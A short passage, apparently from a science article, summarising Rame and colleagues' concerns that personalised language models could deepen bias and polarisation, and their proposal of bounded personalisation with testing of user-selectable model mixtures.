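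Rame and colleagues warn that unrestricted personalisation could reinforce people's biases and worsen political polarisation. They support "personalization within bounds", an idea from earlier work, and suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the bounds. Developers would need to test the mixtures that users can select as well as the individual models, because good behaviour in two models does not guarantee good behaviour in their average.
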